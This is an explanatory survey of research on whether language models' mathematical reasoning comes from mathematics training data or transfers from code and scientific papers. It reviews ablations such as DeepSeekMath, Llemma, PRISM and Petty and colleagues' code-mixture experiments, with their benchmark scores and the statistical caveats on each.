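# Whether mathematical reasoning in language models comes from mathematics data or transfers from other domains

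## What the question asks and how it is tested

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. Large models can also solve mathematical problems, usually by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. They gain this ability by training on an enormous collection of text that includes web pages, computer code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles as well as mathematics. Researchers disagree about what each part contributes. Some hold that models learn mathematics from mathematical text, such as textbooks, worked solutions and proofs. Others attribute much of the ability to transfer, meaning that training on other material improves performance in mathematics. They name code most often, because a program, like a worked solution, reaches its result by small explicit steps. The answer matters to developers because any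 part of a training budget used for code is unavailable for anything else.

### Training stages

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage uses mathematics in a different form. Few companies publish the data they use, but the Allen Institute for AI released the complete training data for *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set during training. Readers can therefore measure what went into each stage.

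Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. The model works through text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If the token that really follows had probability p, the penalty at that position is −log p, which is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a surprise. Training nudges the parameters so that the total penalty falls. The procedure treats an equation and a recipe alike, so a great deal depends on the data mixture, the shares of the different kinds of text. These are the mixtures for Olmo 3, in rounded figures:

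| Kind of text | Pretraining (5.9 trillion tokens) | Mid-training (100 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76% | 27% |
| Academic PDFs | 14% | 5% |
| Code | 7% | 20% |
| Mathematical web pages, or synthetic mathematics | 2.6% | 19% |
| Papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics | 0.9% | none |
| Encyclopaedic text | 0.04% | none |
| Step-by-step "thinking" traces | none | 8% |
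| Questions with answers, and instructions | none | 20% |

The mathematical web pages and the LaTeX papers together come to about 200 billion tokens, or 3.4% of pretraining. This is only a rough guide to how much mathematics the model was trained on, because some of the papers are not about mathematics, and ordinary web pages and academic PDFs also contain mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues also repeated the mathematical web pages, so 34 billion distinct tokens became 152 billion in the mixture.

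In continued pretraining, an existing model keeps predicting the next token, but on a chosen kind of data. Developers call this mid-training when they plan it as a stage before fine-tuning. Olmo 3's mid-training used less than 2% as many tokens as its pretraining, but about a fifth of the mid-training tokens were synthetic mathematics, which language models had written or rewritten for the purpose. A model that has finished only these stages is called a base model.

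Fine-tuning then trains the base model on requests paired with good responses. For mathematics, the pairs are problems with worked solutions, often long ones that another model wrote.

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts each problem many times, an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and an update to the parameters makes the successful attempts more probable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, finds that most of the time and energy in this stage goes to generating attempts rather than updating the model. The developers discarded problems that the model already solved too often, since it could learn little from them. The mathematics data at this stage consists only of questions and final answers, and the model writes the reasoning itself. A gain may therefore be elicitation, in which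 later training makes a model use an ability that it acquired earlier.

### The benchmarks

Four sets of problems recur in the experiments. A model's score on each set is the percentage of problems for which its final answer is correct. The reasoning steps don't affect the score, so a correct answer reached by luck counts as much as one reached by sound reasoning.

GSM8K contains school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. A typical problem might be to find how many rolls a bakery has left if it bakes 60, sells a third of them in the morning and sells 25 more in the afternoon (60 − 20 − 25 = 15). MATH contains 12,500 problems from American secondary-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Many researchers use only MATH500, a fixed subset of 500 test problems, to save computation. OlympiadBench contains problems at the level of national and international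 olympiads. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is an annual competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each year's two exams contain only 30 problems in total.

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of training text that illustrates the olympiad style. The task is to find all integers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. Trying values one by one cannot solve it. The solution starts from the factorisation n³ − 1 = (n − 1)(n² + n + 1), which shows that n³ leaves remainder 1 on division by n² + n + 1, so n⁵ can be replaced by n². The condition becomes that n² + n + 1 divides 2n² + 1. Subtracting twice the divisor leaves −2n − 1, so n² + n + 1 must divide 2n + 1. Since (2n + 1)² equals 4(n² + n + 1) − 3, the divisor must also divide 3. It is therefore 1 or 3, and n is −2, −1, 0 or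 1. The arithmetic is no harder than in the bakery problem, but the solver has to work out which steps to take.

A benchmark's usefulness depends on the model being tested. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on a corpus containing every kind of data scored 54.6% on GSM8K, 26.4% on MATH500, 10.2% on OlympiadBench and 2.9% on the 2025 AIME. A score of 2.9% has almost no room to fall, so the model's AIME score could hardly show whether a change of data had harmed it. By contrast, Olmo 3.1 Think, the strongest of the Olmo 3 family, reached 96.2% on MATH and 78.1% on the 2025 AIME. Fu (2025), in *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described the leading models as saturating olympiad-level datasets.

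Very small models may fail almost every problem, even those in GSM8K. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how much probability such models assign to the correct written answer. They summed the same −log p used in training over the whole answer, then divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure improves smoothly long before a model solves its first problem. But a model can assign a high probability to a good solution without being able to produce one.

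Scores can also rise because the training text resembles the test. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar new ones with solutions. A short training run on equal parts of this material and web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. It also raised GSM8K, which the new problems did not imitate, by 13.9 points, so the model probably picked up more than the manner of one test. (Points are differences between percentages. A rise from 10% to 12% is 2 points, but 20% in relative terms, and some papers report only the relative figure.)

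### Three meanings of "comes from"

The claim that mathematical ability comes from mathematics data, or from something else, can mean several things. S(m, d) denotes the score of a model trained on an amount m of mathematics and other data d.

- Mathematics data is necessary if S(0, d) stays near zero whatever the other data may be. The ability vanishes without mathematics.
- Other data is sufficient if S(0, d) is well above zero for some choice of d. The ability appears from that data alone.
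- Other data adds something at the margin if, with m fixed above zero, a change in d raises the score.

Mathematics data is not necessary if a corpus without mathematics is sufficient to produce the ability. Data from other domains can make a marginal contribution whether or not mathematics data is necessary. For example, code might raise a model's GSM8K score from 50% to 55% but not help a model that had never seen arithmetic.

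The three claims also need different evidence. One success is enough to show sufficiency, provided that the corpus contains no mathematics, but ordinary web text always contains some, in prices, recipes and league tables. Necessity is harder to establish, because a failure with one corpus doesn't rule out success with another. A marginal effect depends on what, if anything, the extra data displaces. In a fixed-budget comparison the total number of tokens stays constant, so adding code means removing something else, while in an additive comparison code is added and nothing is removed.

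An ablation is an experiment that removes an ingredient and compares the resulting models. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training for 100 billion tokens with their final mixture, and again with a mixture that replaced mathematics, code and thinking traces with more web text, questions and instructions. The average score on the mathematics tests was 57.3 with the final mixture and 27.5 with the other. For this model at this stage, the omitted material therefore added about 30 points over what replaced it, but the result doesn't show how much of that gain came from the mathematics data alone.

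The result does not show that mathematics data is necessary, since the score was still 27.5, far from zero, after that data was removed. It also does not show that the remaining data is sufficient, because the model had already trained on a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which may explain the 27.5. Mathematics, code and thinking traces were all removed together, so the loss of code or thinking traces may account for some of the difference.

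### Fu and Khot's conjecture

The idea that code teaches models to reason spread from a December 2022 blog post, *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* In it, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) compared OpenAI's original GPT-3 of 2020 with the GPT-3.5 models of 2022, which, unlike GPT-3, could do chain-of-thought reasoning. The two main differences they saw in training were that OpenAI had fine-tuned the newer models on instructions and had trained them on code. An intermediate model, text-davinci-001, had been tuned on instructions but presumably not trained on code, and it was much worse at step-by-step reasoning. They therefore considered code the "number one suspect" for the source of the ability.

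They supported the idea with three observations. PaLM, a Google model with a small share of code in its training data, could also do chain-of-thought reasoning. The GPT-3.5 model code-davinci-002 had the best results of the time on GSM8K. Procedural programming also resembles solving a task step by step. They acknowledged that these were correlations, that there was "no hard evidence" that code was the cause, and that the idea was a hypothesis they tended to believe. The idea was also narrower than its later reputation suggests. These models had all trained on large amounts of general text, which contains some mathematics, so the comparison concerns what code adds to such text, not whether code alone would be enough.

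Later accounts did not always keep this caution. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) attributes GPT-3's inability to solve mathematical problems to the lack of code in its training, without saying that this was a guess. A newsletter article, Interconnects' *Code*, quoted the list of observations at length and called the evidence circumstantial. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) described the source of chain-of-thought ability as "less clear and still elusive".

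Comparing released models could not settle the matter, and Fu and colleagues saw part of the reason. The training data of code-davinci-002 ran to 2021, later than GPT-3's, and the model could handle 8,192 tokens of text at once, compared with GPT-3's 2,048. OpenAI had therefore probably started from a different base model, which it had not described, in which case code was only one of an unknown number of differences. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities* (2024) reports the same obstacle for a related skill, keeping track of what happens to objects in a text. GPT-3.5 had the skill and GPT-3 seemed to lack it, but too little was known about the training data to tell whether code was the critical difference.

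Models with public parameters do not solve the problem either. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, discuss pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, which are imperfect natural experiments. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained further on code, so it has seen more data in total as well as more code, and comparing the two models cannot separate these effects. Such pairs also compare only the presence and absence of code, so they cannot show how the effect changes with the amount. Petty and colleagues instead trained their own models on data mixtures that they controlled.

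That remains the only way to get a clean comparison, and it is expensive. A single run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from the start of pretraining to the final evaluation, took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at the rental price that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Comparing two mixtures from the start at that size would roughly double the cost, and repeating the runs to measure chance variation would multiply it again. Petty and colleagues could afford five runs per mixture because their models had only 374 million parameters.

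The strongest models of 2026 have settled open mathematical problems, but their developers have not disclosed the data mixtures used to train them. The controlled evidence comes from much smaller models tested on much easier problems. Many of these smaller models get a large part of GSM8K wrong. An effect of code or mathematics data at that scale may or may not hold for the strongest models.

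## Continued training on code and scientific papers: the DeepSeekMath runs

Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain a model several times can instead continue pretraining copies of one finished model on different text and compare the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this while developing a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *DeepSeekMath* that training on code helps with mathematics and that training on scientific papers seems not to. Later experiments have complicated the first conclusion and mostly support the second.

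### The runs with code

Shao and colleagues started with DeepSeek-LLM 1.3B, a general model with 1.3 billion parameters that solved about 3% of GSM8K, and trained copies of it on mathematics, general text and code. The mathematics data was 89 billion tokens of web pages that a classifier had picked from a public web archive because they resembled known mathematical pages. The general text was a sample of DeepSeek's own general corpus. In the two-stage runs, a copy trained on 400 billion tokens of either code or general text, then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. In the one-stage runs, a copy trained on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, either alone or mixed with 400 billion tokens of code.

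Each copy then took the tests in two ways. Without tools, it wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. With Python, it wrote a program whose output counted as the answer.

| Further training | Tokens | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| General text | 400 billion | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Code | 400 billion | 5.9 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
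| Mathematics | 150 billion | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| General text, then mathematics | 550 billion | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| Code, then mathematics | 550 billion | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 550 billion | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |

Without tools, nearly all of the improvement came from mathematics data. Training on mathematics alone added 17.6 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH, while training on code alone added 3.0 and 0.6. The main evidence for code comes from the two runs that ended with mathematics. The copy that trained on code first scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K, 0.9 higher on MATH, and 2.5 higher on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems, than the copy that trained on general text first. On the long-standing question of whether code training improves reasoning, Shao and colleagues wrote, "We believe it does, at least for mathematical reasoning."

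Training on code made a larger difference when the model could use Python. Training on code alone raised accuracy on GSM8K with Python from 2.7% to 12.4%, slightly more than training on mathematics alone did. Part of this gain must come from skill in programming rather than in mathematics, because the model has to write a working program and the computer does the arithmetic.

The loss of that skill also explains why the mixed run did best with Python. When mathematics followed code, the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 25.0% to 12.2%, back to its level before the code training. The mixed run scored 29.3%. Without Python, however, the mixed run did worse than the run on mathematics alone. Shao and colleagues conjectured that a model of 1.3 billion parameters was too small to absorb both kinds of data at once.

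### How firm the small differences are

A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible problems, so every score carries some chance error. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points for both the 21.9% and the 19.1%. The difference between them has a standard error of √(1.1² + 1.1²), or 1.6 points. The 2.8-point advantage of code over general text is about 1.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 5.9 points. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, the advantage is 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.7 and a 95% interval of −0.5 to 2.3. By contrast, the 17.6 points that mathematics data added on GSM8K are more than 14 standard errors.

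This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same problems. Luck in the choice of problems partly cancels out, so the real sampling error is probably somewhat smaller. But the calculation also ignores variation between training runs. Training on the same data in a different order produces a slightly different model, and Shao and colleagues give a single score for each setting. Agreement between GSM8K, MATH and CMATH doesn't remove this doubt, because all three tests compare the same two models.

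Training on code before mathematics thus plausibly helps, but this is not established. The evidence that mixing the two hurts is about as strong, since the mixed run scored 2.9 points (1.9 standard errors) lower on GSM8K than the run on mathematics alone. Accepting one result and dismissing the other as noise would be inconsistent.

The strongest sign of transfer comes from the copies of the model that had no mathematics stage. The copy trained on code solved about 78 GSM8K problems, compared with 38 for the copy trained on general text, a difference of almost four standard errors. But the code-trained copy still failed 94% of the test, and its MATH score of 3.6% was barely above the other copy's 3.2%.

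### What the general-text run controls for

The code-then-mathematics run used 550 billion tokens, and the mathematics run used 150 billion. The general-text run controls for this difference because it had the same number of tokens and the same order of stages as the code-then-mathematics run. The extra general text had little effect, lowering the GSM8K score by 1.4 points and raising the MATH score by 1.3 compared with mathematics alone.

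The two first stages matched in token count, but not necessarily in other ways. The model had already learned from general text in its original pretraining, so it may have gained little from 400 billion more tokens of it. Code was probably less familiar, and other unfamiliar text, such as legal judgments or chess commentary, might have helped as much. The label "code" also doesn't distinguish pure code from notebooks and tutorials that explain a calculation in words.

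The experiment has no run that replaces the code with more mathematics, so it doesn't show whether a developer training on 550 billion tokens would do better with mathematics alone. Such a run would have gone through the 89-billion-token corpus about six times. DeepSeek combined code and mathematics in its final 7-billion-parameter model. It started from a model trained for programming and trained it on another 500 billion tokens, of which 56% came from the mathematical web pages (by then 120 billion tokens), 20% from ordinary code and 4% from mathematical code. The final model reached 64.2% on GSM8K and 36.2% on MATH.

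### Later and parallel results on code

*Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compares Llama 2 with Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion further tokens of code. At 7 billion parameters, the extra code left the GSM8K score roughly unchanged, at 10.5% compared with 11.8% for Llama 2, and raised the MATH score from 3.2% to 4.5%. But Code Llama solved 27.1% of GSM8K when it could write Python. As in the DeepSeek runs, the model solved many more problems by programming than by reasoning in prose.

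*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found a clearer benefit from code and no harm from mixing it with mathematics. Granite 3.3, an 8-billion-parameter IBM model, received about 27 billion tokens of mid-training on each data mixture, and every mixture included general web text. The hard-problem average in the table combines the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025 with MATH500.

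| Mid-training mixture | GSM8K | Average on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 9.0 |
| Mathematics | 72.0 | 36.4 |
| Mathematics and code | 73.5 | 45.0 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 74.2 | 48.8 |

Mathematics data again brought most of the gain. Code added a further 1.5 points on GSM8K, which is less than one standard error, and a substantial 8.6 points on hard problems. But Runwal and colleagues' code data included step-by-step solutions to programming problems as well as pure code, so the model also trained on more long written reasoning, which the hard problems require. The result therefore may not confirm the DeepSeek conjecture that larger models can absorb both kinds of data.

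*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also compares training mixtures, testing four in the mid-training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The code-only mixture scored highest on HumanEval but well below the other three on a set of tests that included GSM8K. Only a mixture with extra code alongside other material improved every score. Zhao and colleagues concluded that pure code does not directly improve reasoning, and that earlier gains may have come partly from text that combines code, prose and mathematics. The DeepSeek result may be an example of this, but we can't check without a breakdown of the code used in training.

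### Training on scientific papers

Developers of mathematical models had long included papers from arXiv, a free online archive used mainly by mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, in their training data. The supply is large, and the source files preserve every formula. Shao and colleagues tested two collections. One was MathPile (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which combines about 348,000 papers with textbooks, encyclopaedia entries and web pages, though more than 85% of its tokens come from the papers. The other contained all of arXiv's LaTeX papers, with comments and bibliographies removed.

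The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for 150 billion tokens on each collection, and a 7-billion-parameter code model trained for 40 billion. The table also includes a comparison run on the corpus of mathematical web pages described in *OpenWebMath* (2023). "Passes" is the number of training tokens divided by the corpus size.

| Model | Further training | Corpus size | Passes | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
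| 1.3 billion | None | – | – | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 billion | MathPile | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | arXiv papers | 28.0 billion | 5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.3 billion | Mathematical web pages | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| 7 billion | None | – | – | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| 7 billion | MathPile | 8.9 billion | 4.5 | 23.6 | 11.5 |
| 7 billion | arXiv papers | 28.0 billion | 1.4 | 28.1 | 11.1 |

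The papers produced no clear gain on either test in either model. The largest change was a loss of 5.4 points on GSM8K, more than three standard errors, when the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MathPile. The same model's success rate at translating informal proofs into Isabelle, a language in which a computer can check them, fell from 21.7% to 16.4% after MathPile and to 11.9% after the arXiv papers. Although papers contain many proofs, Isabelle proofs are a form of code, and the model may have been forgetting how to program. The one exception was on multiple-choice questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 21.1% to about 25% with either collection.

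A model gains less from text it has already seen many times, but repetition cannot fully explain why the arXiv papers helped so little. The small model made 11 passes over the web pages and still quadrupled its GSM8K score, while about five passes over the arXiv papers had almost no effect. The larger model went through the papers only 1.4 times and did not improve either.

Some of the decline may reflect badly formed answers rather than worse mathematics. On a set of four-option science questions, the small model fell from 19.5% to 9.0% after training on arXiv papers, far below the 25% that guessing would give. Azerbayev and colleagues found that Code Llama also scored below the level of guessing, and that it often failed to end its reasoning with a valid answer. A model trained only on papers for 150 billion tokens could easily develop the same fault, which would hide any mathematics it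 had learned.

Shao and colleagues said readers should take the result "with a grain of salt". They had not tested arXiv papers combined with other data, on a larger model, or on tasks closer to what papers contain, such as turning a formal proof into ordinary mathematical prose. Their final model still drew 10% of its training tokens from arXiv.

### Minerva and Llemma

Two earlier successes had seemed to support training on papers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with continued pretraining on technical text. The training mixture was 47.5% mathematical web pages, 47.5% arXiv papers and 5% general text. At 62 billion parameters, GSM8K rose from 33.0% to 52.4% and MATH from 4.4% to 27.6%. At 540 billion parameters, MATH rose from 8.8% to 33.6% but GSM8K only from 56.5%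 to 58.8%, although this largest model trained on far fewer technical tokens than the others. These figures compare PaLM with a model trained on the whole mixture, so the web pages could be responsible for all of the improvement.

Azerbayev and colleagues' Llemma raises the same problem. They continued training Code Llama on a corpus with 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers, 15 billion of mathematical web pages and 11 billion of mathematical code. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 10.5% to 36.4% on GSM8K and from 4.5% to 18.0% on MATH. But they also compared several mixtures in short training runs before choosing one, judging each by the model's perplexity on the MATH training problems. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better and 1 is perfect prediction.

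| Ratio of papers to web pages to code | Share of papers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2:4:1 | 29% | 1.478 |
| 2:4:2 | 25% | 1.482 |
| 4:4:2 | 40% | 1.485 |
| 4:4:1 | 44% | 1.487 |
| 4:2:1 | 57% | 1.487 |
| 4:2:2 | 50% | 1.489 |

The two mixtures with the most web pages relative to papers did best, and Azerbayev and colleagues adopted the first. Doubling the code made perplexity slightly worse in two cases and slightly better in the third. The best and worst mixtures are only 0.7% apart. The comparison favours a higher ratio of web pages to papers, but every mixture was at least a quarter papers, so it cannot show whether Llemma needed the papers at all.

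Perplexity may also overstate how much training on papers helps a model solve problems. The solutions in MATH use LaTeX, and a model trained on many papers will be good at predicting LaTeX whether or not it can do the mathematics. *OpenWebMath* compared 1.4-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 14.7 billion tokens. The model trained on ProofPile, an older corpus of papers, textbooks and formal proofs, had lower perplexity on every branch of MATH than the one trained on general text, but both solved 2.8% of the benchmark's easiest algebra problems. A model trained on mathematical web pages solved 5.6%. The test was small, and these percentages fit five and ten correct answers out of 178. According to Wang and colleagues, ProofPile also draws on the MATH dataset, which could have lowered the perplexity further.

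### Why papers might teach little

In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether papers help in combination with other data, a question the DeepSeek runs left open. They first pretrained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on web text, code and mathematics, excluding scientific books and papers. They then continued training for 600 billion tokens, either on the same mixture or with scientific text replacing part of it. Scientific text processed only with text recognition and filtering gave negligible average gains across more than 20 benchmarks.

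Qin and colleagues attribute this to experts writing papers for other experts. A paper may say "it follows that" where a student would need a page of algebra, so a model trained on it gets the conclusion without the steps. Most benchmark problems require those steps. To test this explanation, they had language models clean up the books and papers, then rewrite many of the papers to add missing steps, definitions and analogies. The rewriting raised the average score across all the benchmarks by 1.27 points compared with cleaning alone.

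The effect on mathematics was small. When the refined scientific text made up half of the mixture, GSM8K scores rose by 1.5 points in the smaller model and 2.4 in the larger, both within sampling error, and MATH scores fell by 0.2 points in each. Because the training budget was fixed, the scientific text replaced half of the mathematics data, about 25 billion tokens. MATH scores may have held steady because the refined text made up for this loss, especially as it included mathematics books and papers. It is equally possible that the lost tokens mattered little because the original pretraining had already included mathematics.

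Even a large gain from rewritten papers would be hard to attribute to the papers, because the rewriting model, Qwen3-235B, has its own mathematical training and draws on it to supply missing steps. The average gain over the cleaned papers was 1.27 points with Qwen3-235B and 0.75 with a weaker rewriting model. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) rewrites papers in the same way for pretraining, on the hypothesis that a stronger model can reconstruct more of the reasoning.

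Science data did help with mathematics in the experiment by Runwal and colleagues, raising the average score on hard problems from 45.0 to 48.8. The data contained worked answers to science questions and no papers. A physics problem solved line by line is more like a mathematics problem than a mathematics paper is, and this similarity may matter more than the subject.

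## Mixing code into ordinary text from the start of training

Continued training shows what code adds to a model that has already learned language and, in most cases, some programming. To measure the effect of code from the start, researchers have to pretrain several models from scratch, each on a different mixture of code and ordinary text. These experiments use small models. They show that code improves arithmetic on multiple-choice tests, but they provide very little evidence about multi-step reasoning problems.

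### Fixed-budget and additive comparisons

Petty and colleagues built their mixtures from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and from code in public GitHub repositories. One number describes each mixture, the code share m, which is 0 for text alone and 1 for code alone. If a model trains on N_total tokens, of which N_code are code and N_lang are ordinary text, then

N_code = m × N_total and N_lang = (1 − m) × N_total.

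In the fixed-budget ("competitive") comparison, N_total stays at 132 billion while m, the share of code, rises from 0 to 0.9. Every model takes the same compute to train, so the design suits a developer deciding how to divide a limited training budget between code and text. But the result measures the value of the code minus the value of the text it replaced. At m = 0.9, only 13.2 billion tokens of text remain, and a model may fail a question because it has read too little English to understand it.

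In the additive comparison, N_lang stays at 132 billion and the code comes on top. Rearranging the second equation gives the total:

N_total = N_lang / (1 − m).

A mixture with m = 0.5 therefore needs 132 / 0.5 = 264 billion tokens, twice as many as text alone. Models trained on more code thus train for longer, which usually improves a model whatever the data. The total also grows quickly with m, so Petty and colleagues stopped at 50% code.

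| Code share | Fixed budget: text + code (billions) | Additive: text + code (billions) | Additive total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 + 0 | 132 + 0 | 132 |
| 20% | 105.6 + 26.4 | 132 + 33 | 165 |
| 50% | 66 + 66 | 132 + 132 | 264 |
| 90% | 13.2 + 118.8 | not run | 1,320 |

To separate the effect of code from the effect of longer training, they also trained language-only baselines on the same total number of tokens as each additive mixture. For example, the baseline for the mixture with 132 billion tokens each of text and code was trained on 264 billion tokens of text.

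This helped with one of their language tasks, translating English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences that put familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions. A straight line fitted to the additive results rises by 16.5 points from no code to all code, while the line for the text-only counterparts falls by 4.8 points. More text did not help with this task, so the improvement must come from the code.

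An additive comparison is hard to interpret without such baselines. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained CodePanGu, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, on largely Chinese text and Python code. They compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained only on text. CodePanGu scored higher on tests of logic, law, science and analogy, and they concluded that code in pretraining improves general reasoning. But CodePanGu had trained on about 42 billion tokens, while Petty and colleagues put PanGu's total at about 26.5 billion, based on its documentation. By that figure, CodePanGu had 58% more data. The comparison included no text-only model trained on the same total, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra data alone.

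The two models also split text into tokens differently, with vocabularies of about 130,000 and 40,000 entries, so their token counts are not exactly comparable. Some of the gains were tiny. Science accuracy rose from 45.9% to 46.1%, and logic accuracy rose from 36.4% to 40.9%, which is consistent with eight and nine correct answers out of 22. Ma and colleagues did not test mathematics.

### Multiple-choice arithmetic

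Petty and colleagues took their arithmetic questions from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. Each question gives a calculation and a list of possible answers, and the model has to pick one without seeing any worked examples. They sorted the questions by the length of the numbers, from one digit to five. With five models for each mixture, each from a different random starting point, they fitted a straight line to the results:

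score = α + β × m.

Here α is the fitted score with no code, and β is the predicted change in score from no code to all code. The table gives the β values that Petty and colleagues report and the scores that their fitted lines imply for no code and half code.

| Digits | Fixed budget: β | No code → half code | Additive: β | No code → half code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.062 | 38% → 41% | 0.172 | 37% → 46% |
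| 2 | 0.095 | 20% → 25% | 0.265 | 17% → 30% |
| 3 | 0.124 | 20% → 27% | 0.330 | 17% → 34% |
| 4 | 0.135 | 22% → 29% | 0.369 | 17% → 35% |
| 5 | 0.121 | 25% → 31% | 0.397 | 19% → 39% |

Accuracy rose with more code in both designs, generally by more for longer numbers. When the budget was fixed, accuracy peaked at 40–50% code and then tended to fall, and this pattern was also clearer for longer numbers.

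A straight line is a poor fit for results that rise and then fall. The two designs use the same models at 0% code, yet the fitted line for five-digit numbers starts at 25% in one and 19% in the other. The fixed-budget line extends to 90% code, so it averages the gains before the peak with the losses after it. The additive coefficients, which are about three times as large, therefore don't show that adding code works three times as well as substituting it.

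The lines for arithmetic probably fit less closely than they appear to. Petty and colleagues' R² column lists values from 0.65 to 0.93 for them. R² is normally the share of the variation in scores that a line accounts for, but the same column gives 0.997 for a task with a slope of 0.006 and 1.000 for one with a slope of zero. A flat line accounts for none of the variation, so the column probably holds 1 − R². If so, the code share accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the fixed-budget arithmetic scores and 22–35% in the additive ones.

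For the additive experiments, Petty and colleagues plot text-only baselines for their language tasks but not for arithmetic, so some of the rise from 19% to 39% on five-digit numbers may come from training on twice as many tokens. The fixed-budget results are better evidence because the total number of tokens did not change. In those experiments, replacing web text with code improved arithmetic until code made up about half the mixture.

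This was a weak baseline, because C4 is general web text, and its filters remove pages that look like code and probably some pages with formulas. Source files contain many numbers and often explanations, since Petty and colleagues left the programmers' comments in. No mixture replaced web text with mathematics instead of code, so the experiment cannot show whether mathematics would have helped more than code.

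The multiple-choice format also makes it unclear whether code taught the models to calculate or only to recognise plausible answers. One question asks for 68,824 × 42,716 and offers five numbers and the words "banana" and "house". Random guessing would be right 14% of the time, or 20% for a model that ignores the two words. Without code, the fitted scores for numbers of two or more digits are 17–25%, which is close to guessing. A model can also find the answer without calculating the exact product. The product must end in 4 and have nine or ten digits, which leaves only 3,839,424,324 and 2,939,885,984, and a rough estimate of 70,000 × 40,000 = 2.8 billion points to the second.

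### What the models lost

Petty and colleagues also looked for tasks on which code hurt performance, and found several that depend on language or factual knowledge. The table gives the slopes in points, again for a change from no code to all code.

| Task | Fixed budget | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −41.6 | −26.3 |
| Finding the shared meaning in a set of related words | −9.3 | −4.9 |
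| General knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Reasoning about imaginary situations | −4.7 | −6.2 |
| Working out what an indirect reply means | −1.3 | +0.6 |

General knowledge fell just as much in the additive runs, where every model trained on the same amount of text, as in the fixed-budget runs, where models with more code trained on less English. The reduction in English text may therefore not explain all of these losses. Petty and colleagues suggest that the proportion of text matters as well as the quantity. The models' limited capacity is another possible cause. DeepSeek's researchers suspected this after their 1.3-billion-parameter model did worse when trained on a blend of code and mathematics, and the models in these runs are less than a third of that size.

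On passive sentences, the text-only baselines also got worse with longer training, by 19.3 points on the same scale, so the additive decline of 26.3 points cannot all be attributed to code. Comparing the two fitted lines is more informative at the largest total, where the model with half code scores 64% and its text-only partner 82%.

These tasks are not typical, because Petty and colleagues selected them for their falling scores. To judge BigBench as a whole, they computed the slope of score against code share for every task, then shuffled the code shares at random and computed the slopes again. For multiple-choice questions with a fixed budget, the real slopes were more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and the top quarter of slopes was higher than chance would produce (p ≈ 0.005). Code thus helped with some tasks and hurt with others. The average slope did not differ reliably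 from chance (p = 0.10), so their summary that code tends to improve performance "in aggregate" is stronger than this result supports.

### Reasoning tests without mathematics

The largest set of runs comes from the AI company Cohere. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. They found that starting with code raised scores in what they call natural-language reasoning by 8.2–8.8% in relative terms.

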